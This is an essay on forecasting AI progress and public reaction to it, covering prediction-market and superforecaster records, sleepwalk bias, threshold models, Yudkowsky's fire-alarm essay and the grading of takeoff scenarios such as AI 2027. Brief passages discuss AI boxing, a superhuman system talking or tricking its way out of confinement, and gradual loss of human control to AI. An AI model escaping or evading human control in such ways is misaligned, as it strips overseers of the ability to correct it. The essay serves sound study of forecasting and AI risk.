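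Many people had made dated forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis, and most of their dates were far too late. In late 2025, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance of yes on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On related questions, 61 forecasters expected the next of these problems to be solved in September 2031, and 21 expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 86% for no proof and 8% for a proof by people and AI together, though few people had traded in it.

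Forecasts of mathematical progress in general did better. In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 29% chance that AI would solve one before 2027. Predicting that some famous problem will be solved is easier than predicting which one. The broad trend was plain by October, when OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*.

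Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, may have come closest on timing. Early in 2025 he said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann proof came about four months after that period ended, but from a different company. Press reports had suggested that DeepMind was working on another of the problems, about fluid flow.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave this remark the most weight when forecasting whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of both experts and superforecasters, but only 2% for 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof released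 in November 2026 can't meet that condition by the end of 2027, so Mayland's 2% could score very well even though the mathematics was finished a year before the deadline. Anyone who read the 2% as a forecast of AI's abilities would have been badly misled.

### Changes of mind

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of the people who build AI, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to a summary by the Limitless Podcast. By November 13, 2026, Patel thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. Patel also expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. In the essay *The avalanche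 that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for these predictions.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, had seen the same progress and expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI would rapidly improve itself until it surpassed every human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two were not forecasting exactly the same thing, but they disagree about how well AI's success in mathematics predicts its success at other work. A computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on running a company or choosing a research project.

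An earlier exchange gives some support to caution. About three years before Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel asked Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, an answer Patel now calls wise and correct. Sanderson foresaw what the gold would mean, a question the 2022 tournament did not cover.

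### Could anyone have picked the best forecasters in advance?

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, although the superforecasters had the best general record and most people looking for reliable AI forecasts in 2022 would have started with them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes in its research review that skill at forecasting in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. But experts don't have a dependable advantage. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study, and suggested that AI experts might do better by using the regular trends in their own field.

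An experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggests that a better way to choose between groups of forecasters is by their recent record on the same kind of question. Between 2021 and 2023, Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks, including MATH. At first, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Few people could have used such a record before 2022, because it barely existed. A record can also go out of date, since by 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the researchers did.

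A person's general view of AI is a much poorer guide to how well they forecast. In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines scored about the same. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't have predicted its turn towards code. But he had also forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz judged that forecast clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. It had happened at Anthropic, according to Amodei, but not everywhere. People who expected fast progress were right more often about what AI would be able to do than about how quickly everyone else would use it.

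The State of AI Report, a yearly review that publishes predictions for the next twelve months, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most of the wrong predictions had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. This did happen, but later. Its predictions were more accurate on research and the AI industry than on investment and geopolitics, though it had made only four predictions in each of the last two areas.

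One good year doesn't prove much about a forecaster. Among 421 people, someone will come first by luck, and anyone who happened to be right about the pace of language models would score well on most of the questions. Cotra, who came third, had been publishing detailed forecasts for years, which makes the result more impressive, but the most famous of those forecasts gave a date that now looks decades late. To find out whether the best forecasters of 2025 were skilled or lucky, we would have to see how they do in later years, preferably on questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

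## How public response changes what could be foreseen

The AI Digest forecasters came close on several benchmarks for 2025 but were much further off on revenue and public concern about technology, both of which depend on how people respond to AI. Gloor (2024), in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, described making similar mistakes about Covid and AI. In each case, Gloor had thought carefully about the trend but missed what people would do once they noticed it.

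### Worlds that do not hang together

Early in the pandemic, Gloor expected countries with lockdowns to do much better than countries without them. The difference turned out smaller because people stayed home without being told to. They read about crowded hospitals, knew somebody who had caught the virus, and did not want to end up in one of those hospitals themselves. Infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold in a month, but only if people keep meeting as often as before.

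Missing this also distorted Gloor's view of lockdowns. They saved fewer lives than a simple model would predict, because people were already avoiding each other. They also cost the economy less, because many customers would have stayed away anyway.

Gloor calls forecasts like this "incongruent". They describe a world in which hospitals overflow and everyone knows an infected person, yet restaurants are as full as before. A forecaster can produce one through sensible steps, estimating infections with one model and assuming that everything else stays the same, without checking whether these conditions could occur together.

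One of Gloor's two examples from AI is that many people who worried about AI had not prepared for a "ChatGPT moment", when people who had never followed the field would suddenly see how far it had come. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became much easier to propose serious measures against AI risk without sounding like a crank.

The other concerns *AI boxing*, the idea of keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer. Early discussions of AI risk dealt at length with whether a superhuman system could talk or trick its way out. Companies connected much weaker systems to the internet because customers wanted them, and then kept improving them. Gloor argues that if more people had expected this, they could have started earlier on industry-wide safety tests that trigger a slowdown when a system fails. Instead, each company developed its own tests.

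Gloor allows that all this may be hindsight bias. It seems absurd now that people could have been indifferent to ChatGPT, but perhaps because we know they weren't. One commenter thought a very different reaction had been quite possible. Policymakers might have taken ChatGPT as proof that AI is helpful and easy to control, industry leaders might have refused to discuss extinction in public, and Britain might have hosted a 2023 summit on innovation instead of safety.

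The commenter has a good point. Gloor's test rules out a world in which a hugely popular new technology gets no reaction, but it can't be used to predict whether the reaction will be fear, excitement or a rush to invest. When governments met in Paris in February 2025 for a later summit in the same series, US vice-president JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and this reaction fitted the technology, as the earlier one had.

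Gloor thinks the ChatGPT moment became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between the release of the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In Gloor's view, describing it before GPT-2 would have been a lot to ask, because many people then expected AI to advance in sudden jumps.

### What people had already written

Kaj Sotala replied to Gloor that commercial release had always been one of his default scenarios, and his published work supports this. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) considered an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and predicted that its owners would be tempted to let it act. They reasoned that when the stakes are high and rivals are fast, anyone who insists on human approval falls behind. Trading algorithms already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one,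 and armed forces planned to move people from giving each order to supervising the machine.

That was a good forecast of the incentive, but a weaker one of the form it would take. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote about traders, armies and corporate managers, not about a chatbot that anyone could use for free. They also still listed confinement and Oracle AI among the most promising safety measures for the medium term. In his reply, Sotala acknowledged that the scenario lacked key details, such as how companies now release general-purpose models.

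The same survey cites a 2012 suggestion by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that matches the ChatGPT moment even more closely. They suggested that governments might regulate AGI only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policymakers. They worried that full AGI might follow soon afterwards, while arms control treaties would take much longer to negotiate. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves thought regulation of AGI unlikely in the near future, because most academics did not see AGI as a serious threat.

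Some people who had read this literature were still surprised. One of Gloor's readers joked that Sotala had hidden a later version of the argument in chapter 22 of a book. Another participant in the discussion gave a more useful explanation. This person had read Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, which describes a gradual loss of control to AI, several times and thought it fairly likely, but had never asked how the world of 2021 would turn into the world of the essay. Had they asked, they would have seen that there might be no clear moment when somebody builds "the first AGI" and has to decide whether to keep it in a box. Gloor recommends writing out a dated scenario because it forces people to ask how such a transition would happen.

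### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert commented that in both Gloor's Covid and ChatGPT examples, forecasters underestimated how strongly people react to danger. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he had named this error *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to expect people to walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources.

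This is partly because it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which are what they think will happen if nobody acts. Malthus is often said to have wrongly predicted mass starvation, but one of Schubert's readers objected that Malthus had only said what would happen if population grew without limit.

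People do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. Schubert lists the financial crisis of 2008, where the danger was hard to see, and climate change, where voters have more immediate worries and each country wants the others to bear the cost. In 1914 the European powers could see the danger but were in conflict with one another. Sleepwalking is also more likely when a disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react, or when the problem is technically harder than people thought. A reader added Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, which opened the second front that German generals had resolved to avoid, and the *Titanic*, whose lifeboats left partly empty even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink.

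Schubert claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, so these cases don't refute him. To do that, we would need to know what people had expected. Another reader pointed out that the only real test is a representative sample of old warnings, which nobody in the discussion had. Without one, we can't tell whether Schubert's list of averted disasters is representative, and Yudkowsky's list of experts who failed to see a breakthrough coming has the same weakness.

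Someone who has learned about sleepwalk bias may overcorrect by assuming that people will respond strongly to every danger. There is some evidence of this in the AI Digest survey, which asked forecasters to think about the public's reaction and found that they overestimated it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A *self-defeating prediction* is a forecast that makes its own outcome less likely because people act on it. Suppose that experts publish a probability p that some disaster will happen, and that governments take more precautions the higher it is. Let the true risk be:

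True risk = 0.6 − 0.5p

If nobody expected the disaster, p would be 0 and the risk would be 0.6. But if the experts publish 0.6, governments react and the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3. It then looks as if the experts exaggerated by a factor of two. If they correct their forecast to 0.3, governments relax a little and the risk rises to 0.45. The forecast matches the risk only when p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4.

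A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that some forecast will always stay accurate after people respond to it if the true risk changes smoothly with the published one. Such a forecast may not exist if people react all at once. For example, a government might do nothing until the published risk reaches 50%, then take measures that cut the true risk from 60% to 10%. Even a forecaster who understood the situation perfectly could not publish a correct number, because the true risk would be 60% after any forecast below 50% and 10% after any forecast of 50% or more.

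The formula also shows why honest forecasting and effective warning can conflict. The accurate forecast of 0.4 leaves a 40% risk, while the exaggerated forecast of 0.6 leaves only 30%. Schubert suggests that this may be why people predict disasters instead of just warning about them. A warning that "disaster will follow if nobody acts" is not very alarming, because everyone knows that somebody will act. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes a similar motive to climate scientists, who are often gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. They may worry that if their forecasts assume people will take countermeasures, people will stop taking them. But once readers notice the exaggeration, they will discount the next forecast, and the 0.5 in the formula will shrink.

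The post recommends publishing *conditional* forecasts instead, such as "60% if governments do nothing, 10% if they take these measures". People's reactions can't falsify a forecast like that, and a government can use it to see how much its choice matters. Unstated conditions may also explain some of the disagreement about AI. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and 5% may agree on the risk with strict regulation and the risk without it, and disagree only about whether strict regulation will happen. Conditional forecasts are hard to grade, however, because only one of the conditions occurs.

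### The disaster that did not happen

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, shows how public response affects later judgements about a risk. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years and enormous sums finding and repairing these programs, and very little went wrong in January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the problem had been a false alarm.

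The quiet new year can't settle whether the danger was serious, because both sides would have expected it. Suppose you thought the danger was equally likely to have been serious or trivial, and that, after all those repairs, the chance of a quiet new year was 95% if it had been serious and 99% if it had been trivial. The quiet new year should then lower your probability that the danger was serious from 50% to 49%.

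This limits Hedden's argument, described earlier, that when an event doesn't happen, we should lower our estimate of how strongly the evidence supported it. The argument still holds, but it applies to the forecast somebody actually made. If engineers said that computers would fail unless people repaired them, and people repaired them, the lack of failures is almost no evidence about whether the engineers were right.

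Sceptics of the Y2K warnings point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious problems. This is some evidence of a false alarm, but it is weaker than it seems because those countries could use software that American companies had already repaired. Successful prevention can also weaken the response to a later danger, since someone who remembers only the warnings and the uneventful night will probably conclude that the experts panicked, and may then discount the next warning.

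### Why small differences can decide a reaction

The examples so far have assumed that we know how people will react to a given forecast. But people also react to each other, which makes their response harder to foresee. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will join in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has.

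Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, on the verge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

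If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Yet Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and, in the second, a lone troublemaker watched by "a group of solid citizens".

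In general, the number who have joined at each step follows the rule:

r(next step) = F(r(now))

Here r is the share of the crowd that has joined, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. If 60% have joined, the next step will include everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has then joined. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would need to know how many people have each threshold. Even an accurate opinion poll wouldn't be enough if it measured only the average.

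That conclusion depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from a population whose average threshold was 25. When people always obeyed their thresholds, the action spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and failed in the rest, although the groups were almost the same. When people made occasional errors, it spread to everyone in every group within 25 steps, because someone always acted before their threshold was reached and kept the action spreading.

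Large groups with a strong interest in acting may therefore be fairly predictable in the end. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even with errors. Some larger groups with too few people willing to go first reliably did nothing without errors, but with errors a stray early act sometimes led everyone to act. This suggests that a forecaster is more likely to predict the eventual mood of a whole country than the reaction of a cabinet or a company board, where one or two people can change the result. Even when a large group's response is nearly certain, we can't tell from the model how long a "step" takes in real life.

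### Surprising before, inevitable afterwards

The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who led them. Many citizens disliked their governments but hid it because showing it was dangerous. Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. Each person saw neighbours who seemed content and concluded that an uprising would fail, so widely disliked governments looked secure. Once a few people protested openly and went unpunished, others became less afraid, and each new protester made protesting safer for the next.

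After the revolution, the incentives reverse. People who had opposed the old government can now say so, and people who had supported it or had not cared have good reason to claim that they opposed it too. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car* notes, in summarizing Kuran's argument, that late joiners present themselves as long-standing members of the opposition. A historian who interviews them will hear that almost everyone was discontented, and will wonder how anyone could have missed it.

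This makes hindsight worse in a way that the laboratory experiments don't capture. Fischhoff's students all read the same passage about the Gurkha war, and only their judgement of it changed. After a revolution, the evidence changes too, because people give testimony about their discontent that wasn't available beforehand, and some of it is false. Even a careful historian with no hindsight bias could therefore overestimate how foreseeable the revolution was.

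One weakness of Kuran's explanation is that it could account for almost any outcome. If an uprising succeeds, we can say that hidden discontent was high enough, and if it fails, that the thresholds were slightly wrong. To test the explanation properly, someone would need to measure private opinion before the event, for instance with anonymous surveys, and compare it with what people said in public.

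### One history, run many times

Researchers can't rerun 1989, but they have rerun the process by which songs become popular. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

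Different songs became hits in different groups of listeners, so success didn't depend only on quality. The song "Lockdown" came 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one group that could see download counts and 40th in another. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, the gap between hits and flops grew, and hits became harder to predict.

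Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. In a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the popularity rankings (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, as in a self-fulfilling prediction, but the very best songs recovered in time.

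Someone who lived in only one of those worlds could easily have explained why its number one song had won. They could have pointed to the tune or the singer, and what they said about the song would have been true. But they couldn't have seen that people in another world had ignored the same song. We also observe public concern about a technology in only one world. The comparison is imperfect, because downloading a song is free and governments have more reasons to act than seeing other governments act. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any account that makes the reaction to ChatGPT sound inevitable.

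### Was ChatGPT a fire alarm?

The best-known prediction about how people would respond to AI comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. They reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five out of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

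Yudkowsky argues that the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave when it rings because they all know that the others have heard it too. In Granovetter's terms, the alarm lowers everyone's threshold at once.

He then predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be impressive advances, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant. No sign short of a working AGI would make everyone agree that AGI was close and let them act without embarrassment. He expected any public panic to be unrelated to how near AGI really was. A Hollywood film might set it off, and it would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

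The part about disagreement has held up very well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and creating art as signs that AGI was imminent, and that AI passed them all without most people drawing that conclusion. Its example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. When AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, observers disagreed about what it meant, and Patel and Erdil still drew very different conclusions from AI's successes in mathematics in 2026.

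Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment has proved much less accurate. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, sent representatives to Britain's summit on AI safety. Officials and professors could now raise the subject without risking their reputations, even though AGI had not arrived. Gloor concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong about at least this, but grants that experts still had not reached a consensus on whether AGI might come soon.

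By 2026 concern was widespread among the public too, though no film had set it off. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published that October, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, described in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

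Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about timing than this suggests. The model behind ChatGPT was only modestly better than ones developers had been able to use for months. But in November 2022, anybody could start using it for free in a chat window. The public reacted to that product launch, and a chart of AI's abilities would not have shown when the launch was coming.

Telling a pollster that you are worried about AI is also much easier than acting on that worry. Someone can be sincerely worried and still vote on the cost of living. Schubert's condition is that a danger must be prominent enough to override more immediate concerns. In 2025, well under 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, so by that measure AI was a long way from meeting the condition.

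Governments have acted, but cautiously. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord covers AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Few people would have predicted that the administration would ask for auditors when its vice-president dismissed talk of AI safety in Paris 19 months earlier. But the commitments are voluntary, and a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law.

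ChatGPT was a fire alarm if an alarm only has to make it respectable to worry, and in that sense Yudkowsky was wrong to say there wouldn't be one. But nothing has yet made people act on the risk the way a fire alarm makes them leave a building. His essay is mostly about this second kind of alarm, since he wanted to persuade readers not to put off work on AI safety until everyone agreed that it was time, and there is still no such agreement.

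Some of his predictions can't be graded yet because he tied them to the arrival of AGI, not a calendar date. He allowed that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years away. If AGI arrives in 2028, the change of mood after ChatGPT will have come about five years before it, which fits his description reasonably well. If it arrives in 2045, the public will have started worrying more than two decades beforehand, and the claim that people react only at the last moment will look badly mistaken.

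## How AI takeoff scenarios are written and graded

A *takeoff scenario* is a dated story, written in advance, of how AI and the world's response to it might develop. Respondents to a forecasting survey can treat each question separately, but a scenario writer has to give answers that could all be true at once. Writing a scenario is therefore a natural remedy for the incongruent forecasts that Gloor described.

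Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, led the writing of two well-known scenarios. The first grew out of an event he planned in June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that participants write plausible histories of the future and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"

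### Writing one period at a time

For his story *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, and asked what 2023 would then be like. He repeated this for each year through 2026.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with more preparation, drawing on measured trends, expert feedback, war games and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

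In the published story, the fictional American company OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails it, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects to catch up. During 2027 AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding and then improves until it far surpasses people. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

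Extending a trend in computing power is fairly routine. The assumption that matters most is how far AI speeds up AI research, because any speedup brings the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call the speedup *uplift*. An uplift of 2 means that people work twice as fast with AI as they would without it, and an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a simple way to extend this trend, which assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

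Months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

The target is the uplift at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target requires log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

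The result depends heavily on the present uplift, meaning how much AI already speeds up programmers, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4. The formula gives May 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

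The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but thought a later date more likely than not. Readers often took the title to mean that the team expected it in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and that the team kept the earlier date partly because changing it would have been annoying. It suggests reading the story as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. If events turn out somewhat slower than the scenario, the team's forecasts were therefore not necessarily wrong.

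### A scenario in which nothing takes off

In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Aalborg University's summary for a course on AI policy, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world gradually over decades while existing institutions keep it under human control.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products through society. A new model is only the first of these. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products and warns that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product built on it is useful. On this account, a benchmark score is poor evidence about AI's effects. Better evidence would be how many people use AI products, what they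 use them for, and whether organisations have changed how they work.

So far that evidence is mixed. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than personal computers or the internet did, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with slow diffusion. But in nearly every department, fewer than one in ten businesses were using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and personal use of chatbots doesn't show that institutions such as hospitals have reorganised their work.

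Both camps can reconcile a lot of evidence with their views. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, and they objected that anyone converted by one model release had probably misunderstood the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that their view and the superintelligence view can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold it. It is therefore more important to find events that the two views predict differently. One is AI sharply accelerating AI research, which *AI 2027* requires. This alone would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept faster invention and still expect its effects to take decades, but they would be wrong if it soon transformed the rest of the economy as well.

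### What detail does to judgement

In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo what a story adds to ordinary forecasts. He replied that writing out each step sometimes shows that a possibility he had dismissed makes sense, and sometimes exposes a hole in the plot that he can't fix. It also raises new questions. He says he would never have asked how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings if his story hadn't reached the point where millions of people were talking to chatbots.

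Detail also makes a story less likely to be true. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, has only about a 35% chance of happening in full. For an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%. Some steps in *AI 2027* were much less likely than that. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in it. Adding one step at 15% to the ten at 90% lowers the chance of the whole story to about 5%.

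People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a bare claim because the story is easier to imagine. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*. But detail can also put readers off. Collier and many others thought parts of *AI 2027* read like science fiction, and some asked why they should trust it at all.

Both reactions come from confusing the story with its conclusion. A particular path to superhuman AI in 2027 may have a 5% chance even if superhuman AI in 2027 is much more likely, because there are other paths. In a discussion of takeoff with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that whenever he sketched a concrete example, people treated it as the only thing his view depended on and thought that changing any detail would refute him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

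A 1989 experiment helps explain why stories are both useful and misleading. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied *prospective hindsight*, in which people explain a future event as if it had already happened. They varied whether an outcome was in the past or the future, and whether people were to treat it as certain or only possible. The timing made little difference, but people who treated the outcome as certain gave more reasons for it, including more specific events that could have led to it.

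This experiment counted the reasons people gave, which doesn't show how many were correct. Business writers nonetheless often cite it as proof that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes. The technique is useful for finding causes that nobody has considered, such as ways a project might fail, but it is a bad way to judge how likely the outcome is, because experiments on hindsight bias show that people mistake an event they can easily explain for one that was likely.

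### How the 2021 story turned out

*What 2026 looks like* came out more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as we would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The grader thought that Kokotajlo had done better on technical claims than on AI's effects on society, and had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

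Kokotajlo's best predictions are impressive. He wrote that by 2025 companies would lose interest in making models bigger and would instead run them for longer before they gave an answer, in teams he called "bureaucracies". Reasoning models and AI agents are close to that. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026, and they did. He also predicted a fight between the United States and China over chip exports, though he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022.

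Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been wrong about other things. He thought new factories would end the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He expected AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies trained them mostly on mathematics, coding and web research. His largest error concerned propaganda. In his story, political groups use AI to censor and persuade so effectively that liberals and conservatives have separate internets by 2026, but nothing that extreme happened.

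The reader spent about an hour grading the predictions, went mostly by intuition, and included lines as vague as "The hype is building". One of the predictions the reader marked as most clearly wrong was that hype would begin to fade in 2024, but another reader thought it was completely right. The prediction was too vague to grade, since two people who had watched the same year disagreed completely about whether it came true.

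### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project included more numbers in *AI 2027*, partly so that it could grade the scenario later. It did so early in 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means exactly on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI took until October, about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

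| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

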